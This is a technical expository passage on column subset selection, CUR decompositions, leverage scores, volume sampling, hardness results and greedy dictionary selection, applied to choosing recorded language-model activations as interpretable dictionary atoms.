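With k = 2, the same 101 tokens can be reconstructed exactly. A single draw by length picks the odd token with a probability of 1.2 per cent, so finding it takes about 84 draws on average. If the first round of adaptive sampling misses the odd token, it is the only one with a residual, so the second round is certain to pick it.

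With t rounds of k/ε columns each, the expected squared error is at most

‖A − A_k‖² / (1 − ε) + εᵗ‖A‖².

Three rounds of 10k columns each reduce the additive term to a thousandth of ‖A‖², but every round requires two passes over the data. A single round of length-squared sampling would need 1,000k columns to reach the same error term.

If each round draws only one column, adaptive sampling becomes a random counterpart of pivoted QR, which always takes the column with the longest residual. Its probabilities are close to those of volume sampling but not the same. In the three-column example with k = 2, it picks the first and second columns with probability 0.25, the first and third with 0.45, and the second and third with 0.30. Selecting more than k columns makes it possible to remove the additive term, either by combining volume sampling with an adaptive round or by running several adaptive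 rounds, as Deshpande and Vempala did in *Adaptive Sampling and Fast Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*.

### Leverage scores

Drineas and colleagues removed the additive term in a single round by changing the probabilities. Expressed through the singular value decomposition, the squared length of token i's activation is

‖aᵢ‖² = σ₁²v₁(i)² + σ₂²v₂(i)² + …,

where vⱼ(i) is the i-th entry of the j-th right singular vector. A token that is important for a direction with a small singular value hardly stands out in this sum. The leverage score drops the singular values and keeps only the first k terms:

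ℓᵢ = v₁(i)² + … + v_k(i)².

A token's leverage score ℓᵢ is the squared length of its column in V_kᵀ, the same matrix on which Golub, Klema and Stewart ran pivoted QR. Leverage scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, so ℓᵢ/k can serve as a probability.

| Column | Squared error if chosen alone | Probability by length | Probability by leverage, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.426 |
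| (0, 1) | 8 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| (2, 1) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| Expected squared error | | 2.4 | 1.83 |

Leverage sampling almost never picks the worst column here, (0, 1), because that column contributes little to the top singular direction. For k = 2, all three columns have a leverage score of 2/3, so the scores do not distinguish the mixture from the pure columns either.

Since vⱼ(i) = wⱼᵀaᵢ/σⱼ, one can also compute the score from the activation itself by dividing its component along each of the top k left singular vectors by the corresponding singular value and adding the squares. *Improving CUR Matrix Decomposition and the Nyström Approximation via Adaptive Sampling* (2013) notes as a drawback that exact leverage scores require at least a truncated singular value decomposition. For activations, this takes a moderate amount of computation because there are far fewer neurons than tokens.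 A first pass can add up the d-by-d matrix AAᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors, and a second pass can score every token.

### Relative-error columns and CUR

The column algorithm of Drineas and colleagues has two variants. One makes exactly c independent draws with probabilities ℓᵢ/k and may draw the same column more than once. The other considers each column separately and includes it with probability min(1, cℓᵢ/k), so it chooses at most c columns on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, either variant achieves

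‖A − CC⁺A‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖A − A_k‖.

This is a relative-error guarantee: if A_k has a small error, so does the projection. For CUR the algorithm goes on to choose r rows, and the same bound then holds for ‖A − CUR‖. The theorems state the following numbers, in which O( ) leaves out a constant factor:

| Variant | Columns c | Rows r, for CUR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of draws | O(k² log(1/δ)/ε²) | O(c² log(1/δ)/ε²) |
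| Number in expectation | O(k log k · log(1/δ)/ε²) | O(c log c · log(1/δ)/ε²) |

The factor k log k arises because the sample must cover every important direction. Suppose the tokens fall into k groups, each with its own direction and the same total leverage. The sample must then include a token from every group, which is the coupon collector's problem. With ten groups this takes about 29 draws on average, because most of the later draws land in groups already sampled.

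Choosing rows amounts to solving a regression problem on a sample. The algorithm fits an activation's coefficients at the r chosen neurons and weights each neuron to correct for its chance of selection, which is where the weights in U come from. Drineas and colleagues were the first to prove that every matrix has a relative-error CUR approximation of this kind.

These theorems guarantee little for matrices with as few rows as a small activation matrix. A more detailed version for the exact variant sets c = 3200k²/ε² and succeeds with probability at least 0.7. Even for k = 1 and ε = 1, that is 3,200 columns, far more than the 512 that suffice to reconstruct any activation of 512 neurons. Mahoney considers the constants in the k log k variant quite reasonable, but the number of rows, r, also grows quickly. *Improving CUR Matrix Decomposition and the Nyström Approximation via Adaptive Sampling*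 gives r in terms of k and ε as of order k log²k/ε⁴, where the factor 1/ε⁴ is 10,000 for ε = 0.1. A CUR approximation that uses all the neurons saves nothing when encoding a token.

The comparison with A_k also favors CC⁺A, which may have rank well above k. Drineas and colleagues show that a modified reconstruction from the same columns satisfies the same bound with rank at most k, so the guarantee does not depend on the extra rank.

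To select exactly k columns, Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas sample about k log k columns of V_kᵀ by leverage score, then run a pivoted QR algorithm on the sample to choose k of them. With high probability, the error is at most of order k√(log k) times that of A_k. Volume sampling has a better bound, √(k + 1), but at the time Mahoney regarded this result only as proof that columns meeting the bound exist.

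### The case for interpretability

In 2009 Mahoney and Petros Drineas presented CUR to a general scientific audience as a tool for interpreting data. Their algorithm chooses columns and rows separately by leverage and joins them with U = C⁺AR⁺. Each of the two projections has an error of at most 1 + ε/2 times that of A_k, and adding the two gives a bound of 2 + ε for CUR. The formula for the error of CUR gives a tighter bound of √2(1 + ε/2), because the squared error is at most the sum of the squares of the two projection errors. When ε is small, choosing rows and columns independently therefore gives at most about 41 per cent more error than the truncated singular value decomposition.

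Mahoney's monograph illustrates the argument for interpretability with artificial data on 2,000 genes, each measured 14 times. The activity of 200 genes follows a sine wave, another 200 decay exponentially, and the remaining 1,600 are noise. The top two singular vectors account for 64 per cent of the variance and separate the groups well, but each mixes the wave with the decay, so it would be wrong to interpret either vector as an underlying biological process. A gene chosen from the sine-wave or decay group would show one of the real patterns, with some noise.

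One of the real data sets in the 2009 study records the activity of 5,520 genes in 31 patients with three types of cancer. Mahoney's 2010 account compares the genes' leverage scores with their information gain, which measures how much a gene's activity reveals about the type of cancer. Leverage scores use no information about the diagnoses, yet the two measures were strongly correlated, including for the 12 genes with the highest leverage. The chosen genes therefore helped distinguish the cancers as well as reconstruct the matrix.

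Related studies found that a small subset of the measurements can preserve the structure of genetic data. In *PCA-Correlated SNPs for Structure Identification in Worldwide Human Populations*, Paschou, Ziv and colleagues (2007) studied SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. For 11 populations from around the world, they could in most cases recover the population structure with 99 per cent less genotyping. Bodor, Mahoney and colleagues report that a few per cent of the probes in a large gene-expression data set classified samples as well as the full set.

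Mahoney himself points out a selection bias in this evidence. Leverage and information gain agree especially well when the data form clear clusters along the top singular vectors, and researchers tend to present such data. The results also concern selecting genes and SNPs, which correspond to neurons in an activation matrix. They offer much less support for selecting tokens, which correspond to patients.

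The applied work also often departs from the sampling theory, for instance by taking the columns with the highest scores. This can select duplicates. If two tokens have the activation (1, 0) and three have (0, 1), the leverage scores for k = 2 are 1/2 for each of the first two and 1/3 for each of the others. Taking the two highest scores selects the two identical (1, 0) tokens and leaves a squared error of 3, while taking one token of each kind would leave no error.

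### Are high-leverage columns outliers?

Statisticians used leverage scores to find suspect observations long before anyone used them to sample columns. In regression, leverage measures how strongly one observation can pull the fitted line towards itself. A common rule of thumb is to check an observation for errors if its leverage is more than two or three times the average. Mahoney illustrates this with a classic data set of ten wood beams, in which the point with the highest leverage visibly lies apart from the rest. A method that selects such points more often may fill the dictionary with errors and outliers.

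The 101 tokens show how strong the preference can be. For k = 1, the odd token has leverage 0 and each of the others has 0.01. For k = 2, the odd token's leverage rises to 1 while the others stay at 0.01, so half of all draws go to that token.

Mahoney replies that an outlying observation can be particularly informative if it is genuine. He also doubts that the rule of thumb suits large, sparse data sets. In a matrix of 65,031 emails and 92,133 terms from the energy company Enron, with k = 10, the highest score was nearly a hundred times the average, and the next few were only slightly lower. A huge number of terms exceeded the usual threshold, and it is implausible that all of these are errors. High scores among SNPs have a biological explanation, because each SNP goes back to a single mutation in human history and often cannot be expressed well in terms of other SNPs.

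The reply is convincing for reconstruction, because without the odd token, no combination of the other 100 can produce the second direction. It is less convincing for interpretation, because a score of 1 could equally come from a rare but real feature or a recording fault.

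## How many columns are enough, and what cannot be computed, 2010 to 2026

By 2009 there were two main kinds of guarantee. Volume sampling kept exactly k columns but allowed up to k + 1 times the squared error of A_k. Leverage sampling came within a factor of 1 + ε, but it needed at least on the order of k log k columns. Between 2010 and 2014 several groups worked out how the guaranteed error falls with each additional column, and they showed that no algorithm can guarantee more than a slightly lower error. Meanwhile, complexity theorists studied how hard it is to find the best columns.

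### Choosing more than k columns

In 2010 Deshpande and Rademacher showed how to carry out volume sampling in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the matrix. They also replaced the random draw with a deterministic choice that is at least as good as the average. Guruswami and Sinop (2011), in *Optimal Column-Based Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction*, let the same algorithm choose r columns, where r can be larger than k, and proved that

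‖A − CC⁺A‖² ≤ (r + 1)/(r + 1 − k) · ‖A − A_k‖².

To come within a factor of 1 + ε, it is therefore enough to choose k/ε + k − 1 columns.

The proof starts from the exact formula for volume sampling. With r columns, the expected squared error is r + 1 times S_{r+1}/S_r, where S_r is the sum of all products of r different squared singular values. Guruswami and Sinop bound this ratio by showing that it can only rise when the singular values become more equal. A counting argument gives the same bound. In any product of r + 1 different squared singular values, at most k factors come from the top k, so at least r + 1 − k come from the values that A_k discards. Taking out one discarded factor leaves a product of r values. Counting every product once for each discarded factor therefore gives

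(r + 1 − k) S_{r+1} ≤ (σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …) S_r,

and the sum in brackets is the squared error of A_k.

For k = 100, the first few extra columns make most of the difference:

| Columns chosen | Guaranteed multiple of the squared error of A₁₀₀ | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 10.1 | 1.91 |
| 199 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 299 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1,099 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

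The limit in the first row comes from the simplex example of Deshpande and colleagues. The other limits are 1 + k/r, up to terms that vanish as the matrices grow. To guarantee a factor of 1 + ε, an algorithm needs at least about k/ε columns, so the method of Guruswami and Sinop uses at most about k more than necessary.

### Why k columns are not enough

The matrix that establishes the limit 1 + k/r goes back to Deshpande and Vempala. Its tokens are divided into k groups of equal size. All tokens in a group share one direction, and each token also has its own small component, of squared length δ, perpendicular to everything else. A_k keeps the k shared directions and loses little more than these individual components, so its squared error is about δ per token.

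Every column of the matrix mixes a shared direction with a private component. Averaging s chosen columns from one group gives an estimate of the shared direction, but the average still contains private components with a total squared length of δ/s. Each unchosen token then has a squared error of about δ(1 + 1/s). Dividing the r columns evenly among the k groups is best, and gives s = r/k and a ratio of 1 + k/r.

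Activations could plausibly have this structure, with tokens that share a feature but differ in everything else about their contexts. A singular vector averages out those differences over the whole group, but when the atoms must come from identifiable pieces of text, ten chosen tokens can average them over only ten contexts.

### Keeping the rank at k

The projection CC⁺A can have rank r, so the comparison with A_k allows it more dimensions. Boutsidis, Drineas and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *Near-Optimal Column-Based Matrix Reconstruction*, worked on the problem at about the same time and removed this advantage. They compare A_k with the best matrix of rank k whose columns lie in the span of the chosen ones. Their deterministic algorithm guarantees a squared error of at most

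1 + 1/(1 − √(k/r))²

times that of A_k. For k = 100, the factor is 5 with 400 columns and 3.05 with 1,099. It never falls below 2, however many columns the algorithm chooses.

A round of adaptive sampling brings the error factor close to 1. If a first batch of columns leaves f times the squared error of A_k, sampling s more columns according to their residuals reduces the expected factor to at most 1 + fk/s. With a large first batch, f is close to 2, so about 2k/ε columns are enough for a factor of 1 + ε when ε is very small. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first batch is still a noticeable part of the total, which is roughly 4,100 columns even with the best division between the two steps.

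Extra columns help less in the spectral norm, which measures the error in the worst direction. There Boutsidis and colleagues guarantee a factor of

1 + (1 + √((ρ − k)/r))/(1 − √(k/r)),

where ρ is the rank of A, and they show that its growth is of the best possible order. The rank cannot exceed the number of coordinates, so the bound does not depend on the number of tokens. With 4,096 coordinates, k = 100 and 1,099 columns, the factor is about 5.2. A selection with a total error close to the optimum can thus still miss much of a direction that matters for only a few tokens.

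### CUR with the fewest rows and columns

Matching upper and lower bounds for CUR came slightly later because the errors from choosing columns and rows add up. Boutsidis and Woodruff (2014), in *Optimal CUR Matrix Decompositions*, achieved a squared error of at most 1 + ε times that of A_k using on the order of k/ε columns, k/ε rows and a matrix U of rank k. They also proved that, up to constant factors, none of these three numbers can be smaller. The best earlier algorithm needed on the order of k/ε² rows.

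Their method chooses the columns in three stages. It samples about k log k columns by approximate leverage scores, uses a deterministic procedure to reduce them to a number proportional to k, and then adds about k/ε columns by adaptive sampling. It chooses the rows in the same three stages, but the sampling probabilities for rows depend on the columns already chosen.

The columns span a space of about k/ε dimensions. Covering all of it would take about k/ε rows in the first stages, and adaptive sampling would then have to add about k/ε² more. Boutsidis and Woodruff avoid this by first finding a k-dimensional subspace within the span of the columns that approximates A almost as well as any other in that span. They choose rows for this subspace only. The same subspace gives U its rank of k, so the final approximation has no higher rank than A_k.

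The randomised version's running time is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries of A. This helps with neurons that are zero on most tokens, but less with layers whose coordinates are nearly always nonzero. A deterministic version also exists, but it is slower. The number of rows remains a problem for a small model. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, k/ε is already 1,000, while a layer of 512 neurons has only 512 rows.

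### Matrices with decaying singular values

A factor of 101 for 100 columns requires an unusual set of singular values. The theorem of Guruswami and Sinop holds for every k up to r at once, so it also guarantees that the squared error of 100 chosen columns is at most 101/51, or about 1.98, times that of A₅₀.

Suppose A has several thousand singular values, equal to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The squared error of A₅₀ is then about twice that of A₁₀₀, so 100 columns have at most about 4 times the squared error of A₁₀₀. The exact formula for volume sampling gives an average factor of about 2.5. With this kind of decay, the factor stays roughly constant as k grows, whereas the general bound grows in proportion to k.

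Faster decay of the singular values does not always give a better factor. If each squared singular value is half the one before, volume sampling of 100 columns gives, on average, about 50 times the squared error of A₁₀₀. But the squared error of A₁₀₀ is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so 50 times that is still negligible.

Volume sampling does worst on a matrix with k large singular values of similar size, followed by a sudden drop to many small ones of similar size. Guruswami and Sinop's proof leads to the same pattern because it replaces the top k squared singular values with their average and the remaining ones with their own average. Choosing only a few more columns than k protects against a badly placed drop. For k = 100, choosing 110 columns instead of 100 lowers the guaranteed factor from 101 to about 10.

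### Finding the best k columns is NP-complete

These guarantees compare the chosen columns with A_k. Finding the best possible set of k columns is a different problem, and Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas left open how hard it is. Shitov (2017) proved in *Column subset selection is NP-complete* that it is NP-complete for the Frobenius norm. A problem is NP-complete if one can check a proposed answer in polynomial time and a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem whose answers are that easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

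The proof reduces a classical NP-complete problem to column selection. The problem is to colour each point of a network with one of three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Shitov builds a matrix with one column for each link and three for each point, one per colour. A point's three columns all have a 1 in that point's row, and each has a tiny entry t³ in the row for its colour. A link's column has t² in the rows of its two endpoints, t⁵ in all three colour rows, and t in a last row, where the points' columns are zero.

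The number of columns to be chosen equals the number of points. The total error can stay within a certain threshold only if the selection contains exactly one column for each point, which assigns each point a colour. The best approximation of a link's column is very nearly t² times the sum of the columns chosen for its endpoints. If the endpoints have different colours, this approximation matches two of the three colour rows and misses the third, giving a squared error of t¹⁰. If they have the same colour, it has 2t⁵ in one colour row and zero in the other two, so each row is off by t⁵ and the squared error is 3t¹⁰. The total error therefore stays within the threshold only if no link joins two points of the same colour.

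The differences in error are tiny. For a triangle, t is 1/864, and colouring two of its corners alike raises the total squared error by about two parts in 10²⁴. A difference that small would not matter when selecting activations, so the theorem leaves open whether a fast algorithm could come very close to the best k columns. The theorem also applies only when k grows with the matrix. For fixed k, trying every set of k columns takes polynomial time, although this is infeasible with 8 billion tokens even for quite small k.

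### Coming close to the best k columns is also hard

Çivril (2014), in *Column Subset Selection Problem is UG-hard*, had already addressed approximation, but his theorem depended on the Unique Games Conjecture. This concerns networks in which every point must receive one of a fixed number of labels. Each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies nearly all the rules from networks where every labelling breaks nearly all of them. (NP-hard means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.)

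Çivril gives each combination of a point and a label its own column, and again selects as many columns as there are points. The columns for two neighbouring points are perpendicular if their labels satisfy the rule between them, and overlap slightly if the labels break it. If some labelling satisfies nearly all the rules, the corresponding columns are almost all perpendicular, and together they approximate the unchosen columns with less error than any selection can in a network where most rules must fail. An algorithm that could approximate the smallest error closely enough could therefore distinguish the two kinds of network.

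The gap in this proof is about 1.3 per cent of the squared error with 25 links at each point, the fewest that the proof allows, and it shrinks as the number of links grows. The theorem therefore rules out approximation to arbitrary accuracy, but it does not rule out an algorithm that always comes within a constant factor, such as 2, of the best k columns. Çivril considered a constant factor an interesting goal.

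His theorem also covers CUR when U is the pseudo-inverse of the block where the chosen rows and columns meet. The proof uses the case where every row is chosen. The block is then C and R is A, so CUR becomes CC⁺A and the problem is the same as column subset selection. The argument also works for the optimal U, because C⁺AA⁺A equals C⁺A. But it does not specifically address CUR with only a few rows, which is the case of practical interest.

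Çivril's theorem depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which remained open for more than a decade after he wrote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version for Lean. Together, the proof and Çivril's theorem imply that, unless P = NP, there is some accuracy beyond which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best k columns for every matrix.

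Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, examine criteria that judge the chosen columns by themselves rather than by reconstruction error, such as their volume or how close they are to being linearly dependent. Most of these criteria are also NP-hard to optimise, and many are hard to approximate closely. The proofs use collections of three-element sets. Each set becomes a column with three entries of 1/√3, and two columns are perpendicular exactly when their sets have no element in common. Finding enough perpendicular columns then amounts to covering all the elements without overlap, a classical NP-complete problem. One exception is minimising the total squared length of the chosen columns, which only requires taking the shortest ones, though these are seldom the columns anyone wants.

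### How the guarantees and the hardness results fit together

A fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of 1 + ε, even though approximating the best k columns to arbitrary accuracy is hard, because it chooses more than k columns. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, it chooses 1,099 columns, and their squared error is at most 1.1 times that of A₁₀₀. The best 100 columns cannot have a smaller error than A₁₀₀, so the 1,099 columns also have at most 1.1 times the squared error of the best 100. The hardness theorem applies to algorithms that must achieve this kind of accuracy with exactly 100 columns.

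For exactly k columns, the fast algorithms guarantee only a squared error at most k + 1 times that of A_k. This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns getting within a factor close to 1 of the best k columns' error. Even the best k columns can be much worse than A_k. For the simplex, their squared error is close to k + 1 times that of A_k.

A dictionary can usually use more columns, so NP-hardness is not a serious obstacle to low reconstruction error. But because of it, one can seldom prove that a particular set of 100 tokens is the best. This matters more if the choice of tokens is supposed to be meaningful, because quite different sets may have nearly the same error.

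### What the bounds promise for real activations

A bound relative to A_k is useful only if A_k itself has a small error. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how the singular values of activations decay in several families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They distinguish attention outputs, which come from the parts of a layer that move information between tokens; MLP outputs, which come from the parts that process each token separately; and the residual stream, which is the running total to which both are added.

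Their main measure is the effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the jth singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. They also replaced activations with approximations built from the top singular directions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The score runs from 0 per cent when the activations are set to zero to 100 per cent when they are intact. The last two columns of the table are for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, with 10 million activations of each kind.

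| Activations | Effective rank, share of dimensions | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Directions needed to recover 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | about 60% | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| MLP outputs | about 90% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 100% | 96.9% |

Directions can differ in importance even when the effective rank is 90 per cent. In the three-column example, the two singular values give an effective rank of 1.82 out of 2, or 91 per cent, yet the first direction accounts for 86 per cent of the squared entries. Effective rank uses the singular values themselves, while the reconstruction error uses their squares, which differ more. The last column of the table is therefore more informative. For MLP outputs and the residual stream, even the directions with small singular values affect the model's predictions.

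Guruswami and Sinop's proof gives a tighter bound for activations than their final statement, which drops a factor. Since A has at most d nonzero singular values, this factor is (d − r)/(d − k) when r is at most d, so the bound falls to zero when the number of columns, r, reaches the number of coordinates, d. For a layer of 512 neurons, 259 columns guarantee an error no larger than that of A₁₀₀. With 4,096 coordinates, 1,099 columns guarantee a squared error at most 0.825 times that of A₁₀₀, compared with 1.1 times under the published bound.

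But 100 directions are far too few for these activations. Recovering 99 per cent of the performance takes about 1,602 directions for attention outputs and 3,969 for the residual stream. To guarantee a squared error no larger than that of A_k for these values of k, one needs 2,955 columns for the attention outputs and 4,093 for the residual stream. Any 4,096 linearly independent columns would reconstruct every activation exactly. For the residual stream, then, the theorem promises almost nothing that an arbitrary basis of recorded activations would not also provide. (These figures concern squared error. Two approximations with the same squared error can still affect the model's predictions differently.)

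Slowly decaying singular values also make the top k singular vectors unstable. If σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are nearly equal, a small change in the data can replace one direction with another and change the leverage scores. Damle shows that this need not harm the reconstruction. Using k approximate singular vectors to select columns multiplies the error bound only by the ratio of the error of projecting A onto those vectors to the error of A_k. Two samples of text could therefore lead to different tokens but equally good reconstructions, which is acceptable for compression but complicates interpretation.

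Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, because in rare cases these outliers inflated the variation along certain directions. If they were left in, pivoted QR would choose them first.

If all d singular values are equal, any r linearly independent columns give the same reconstruction error, a fraction 1 − r/d of the sum of squared entries. For 1,099 columns and 4,096 coordinates, that is 73 per cent. Real activations are not that uniform, but the closer they come to it, the less the reconstruction error helps in deciding which tokens belong in a dictionary.

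## When chosen columns give sparse codes and true features, 2008 to 2026

Once a dictionary holds d linearly independent activations, the projection error is zero and cannot be used to choose further columns. The codes are also usually dense. With 512 independent activations from a layer of 512 neurons, each activation has exactly one code, and typically all 512 of its coefficients are nonzero.

### Short codes are not sparse codes

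With more than d columns, every activation has infinitely many exact codes, and the pseudo-inverse returns the shortest. One could therefore choose the columns that keep these codes short. If A has rank d and the dictionary holds m ≥ d columns, the best known guarantee is

‖C⁺A‖² ≤ d(n − d + 1)/(m − d + 1).

Volume sampling was already known to achieve this on average. Kozyrev and Osinsky add a deterministic algorithm that always achieves it, in time proportional to the number of tokens, n. For small dictionaries, earlier deterministic algorithms with the same guarantee took time that grew at least as fast as n², which is too slow for billions of tokens.

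The bound limits the average squared length of a code to just under d/(m − d + 1). For d = 512 neurons, this ratio is 512 with m = 512 columns, 1 with 1,023 columns and 0.14 with 4,096 columns.

Kozyrev and Osinsky reach the bound by turning the problem back into column subset selection. They first transform A so that its rows are orthonormal, which leaves the codes unchanged. They then give every token an extra coordinate of its own, with a tiny value ε, so that all the columns become linearly independent. Suppose an unchosen token has an exact code x on the original coordinates. Its squared error on the extra coordinates is

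ε²(1 + ‖x‖²),

because no chosen column can supply the token's own ε, and each chosen column brings in its own ε multiplied by its coefficient. Selecting columns to minimise the error of the extended matrix therefore keeps the codes short, and there is a reason to choose columns beyond the first d.

However, a short code need not be sparse. If a dictionary contains ten copies of an atom, the shortest code for that atom gives each copy a coefficient of 0.1. Its squared length is 0.1, while the code that uses a single copy has a squared length of 1. Minimising code length does not select for pure features either. In the three-column example, the squared lengths of the codes add up to 4 for each of the three pairs of columns, which equals the bound.

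### Finding a sparse code: matching pursuit

Finding the sparsest code over a given dictionary is NP-hard, so practical methods are often greedy. Matching pursuit first rescales all atoms to length one. It then picks the atom whose inner product with the activation is largest in absolute value, subtracts the activation's component along that atom, and repeats with the residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms by the same rule, but after each pick it uses least squares to refit the coefficients of all atoms picked so far.

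Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary consists of the columns (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The activation's inner products with these columns, rescaled to unit length, are 3, 1 and 3.13, so matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) both pick the mixture (2, 1) first. This leaves a residual of (0.2, −0.4), and both pick (0, 1) next. Matching pursuit then has a residual of (0.2, 0) and needs the third column as well. OMP refits both coefficients and gets an exact code, 1.5 times (2, 1) minus 0.5 times (0, 1). The pure columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) give an equally sparse exact code without a negative coefficient, 1.5 times (2, 0) plus (0, 1).

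OMP can also miss the sparsest code. Let the atoms be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5), and let the activation be (1, 1, 0), the sum of the first two. When the atoms are rescaled to unit length, the third has the largest inner product with the activation, 1.33 compared with 1 for each of the others, so OMP picks it first. Limited to two atoms, OMP ends with a squared error of 0.2, although the first two atoms reconstruct the activation exactly.

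Such failures require atoms that point in similar directions. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms, and here it is 0.67. A classical theorem guarantees that OMP finds the code of any activation built from K atoms if

μ < 1/(2K − 1).

This condition is demanding. Very large dictionaries can have coherence as low as 1/√d, or 0.044 in 512 dimensions, but even then the theorem covers only codes with up to 11 atoms. For a dictionary of recorded activations, the limit may be much lower. If any two activations in it meet at an angle of less than 70 degrees, the guarantee applies only to codes with a single atom.

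*Self-Expressive Decompositions for Matrix Approximation and Clustering* (Dyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 2015) introduces SEED, which selects columns and then uses OMP to compute a sparse code for every data point over them. Each step selects the column x that maximizes xᵀx − bᵀW⁻¹b, where b holds the inner products of x with the columns already chosen, and W holds the inner products of those columns with one another. This quantity is the squared length of the residual of x, so the selection is pivoted QR computed from inner products. On photographs of a face under different lighting, SEED chose a varied set, while random selection returned many similar images. But the selection also has to stop after at most d columns, so the codes are sparse only if a basis of d or fewer columns happens to allow it.

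### Choosing a dictionary for sparse codes

Krause and Cevher (2010), in *Submodular Dictionary Selection for Sparse Representation*, build sparsity into the choice of columns. They limit the size of the dictionary to m atoms and the code of each data point to K of them. For a dictionary D, the objective is the average reduction in squared error:

F(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ [‖aᵢ‖² − min ‖aᵢ − C_S C_S⁺aᵢ‖²],

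where the minimum runs over all sets S of at most K atoms from D, and C_S holds the atoms in S. The aim is to make F(D) as large as possible.

If the candidates are the activations themselves and K = m, this is column subset selection. With a smaller K, adding an atom can still help after the dictionary spans the whole space, because K atoms may then be enough to represent some activation. In the three-column example with K = 1, adding (2, 1) to the two pure columns reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.

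A sparse objective does not automatically favour pure columns. The table shows the total squared error for each pair under three rules.

| Chosen pair | Any combination | One atom per token | Two atoms, no negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) and (2, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) and (2, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With one atom per token, the pairs that contain the mixture have lower error. This result depends on how often each activation occurs. If the data contained two copies of each pure column, the pure pair would have an error of 1 and the other pairs 1.6. With two atoms per token and non-negative coefficients, only the pure pair reconstructs every column, because neither pure column is a non-negative combination of the other two columns. Krause and Cevher allow negative coefficients, so for K = 2 their objective would be the same for all three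 pairs.

Maximising F is hard for two reasons: there are too many dictionaries to try, and even evaluating one of them requires the best K atoms for every data point. Krause and Cevher add atoms greedily, always taking the one that raises their estimate of F most. One version uses OMP for the inner problem. A much faster version treats the atoms as if they were perpendicular, so the gain for a data point is the sum of its K largest squared inner products with the atoms. If no data point is longer than 1, the fast version guarantees

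F(D) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F(D*) − (2 − 1/e)Kμ,

where D* is the best dictionary and μ is the coherence of all the candidates.

In 512 dimensions, with μ = 0.044 and K = 10, the subtracted term is 0.72 and the first term is at most 0.63, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, even for nearly ideal candidates. Krause and Cevher nevertheless consider the subtracted term negligible in most realistic settings with many dimensions and incoherent atoms.

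The method did much better in experiments. Krause and Cevher collected candidates from six standard bases for signals in 64 dimensions, such as wavelets and cosines, and discarded some until the coherence was 0.5. They drew a hidden dictionary of 64 atoms at random from the 245 that remained, and used it to make 100 signals of five atoms each. The OMP version recovered the hidden dictionary exactly in all 50 trials, although the theory guarantees nothing at this coherence. But the true atoms were among the candidates. If the candidates were recorded activations, this would require every true feature to occur on its own in some token.

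### Why greedy selection works on correlated columns

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) explains part of this gap between theory and practice. Coherence depends only on the most correlated pair of candidates, so one moderately correlated pair makes Krause and Cevher's bound trivial. Das and Kempe instead measure how much more a group of atoms explains together than its members explain separately.

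Let R²(S) be the fraction of an activation's squared length that the atoms in S explain. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of

Σⱼ [R²(L ∪ {j}) − R²(L)] / [R²(L ∪ S) − R²(L)],

where j runs over the atoms in S, S contains at most K new atoms, and L is any subset of the atoms already chosen. If γ is at least 1, R² is submodular. A low ratio means that some atoms are of little use until others join them, which misleads a greedy method. For the activation (0, 1), the atom (2, 0) explains nothing and (2, 1) explains 20 per cent, but together they explain all of it. Starting from an empty set, the ratio is 0.2.

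Forward regression, which always adds the atom that raises R² most, achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best R² possible with K atoms. For OMP the fraction is 1 − e^(−γλ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products among any 2K of the rescaled atoms. γ is never smaller than λ, and it was much larger on the data sets that Das and Kempe tested. This helps explain why greedy methods often work on nearly dependent columns, for which λ is close to zero.

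For dictionary selection, they prove that Krause and Cevher's fast algorithm achieves at least

(1 − 1/e) · γ/λ_max

of the best F, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue for any K atoms. If every pair of candidates has a cosine of 0.5 and K is 10, λ_max is 5.5 and γ is at least 0.5, so the algorithm is certain to achieve about 6 per cent of the best value. Krause and Cevher's bound is far below zero in this case, so this is progress, but still a weak promise. The version that uses OMP has a weaker guarantee. *Revisiting Matching Pursuit* (2023) adds that the available guarantees deteriorate as the number of atoms grows, regardless of how many signals there are to learn from.

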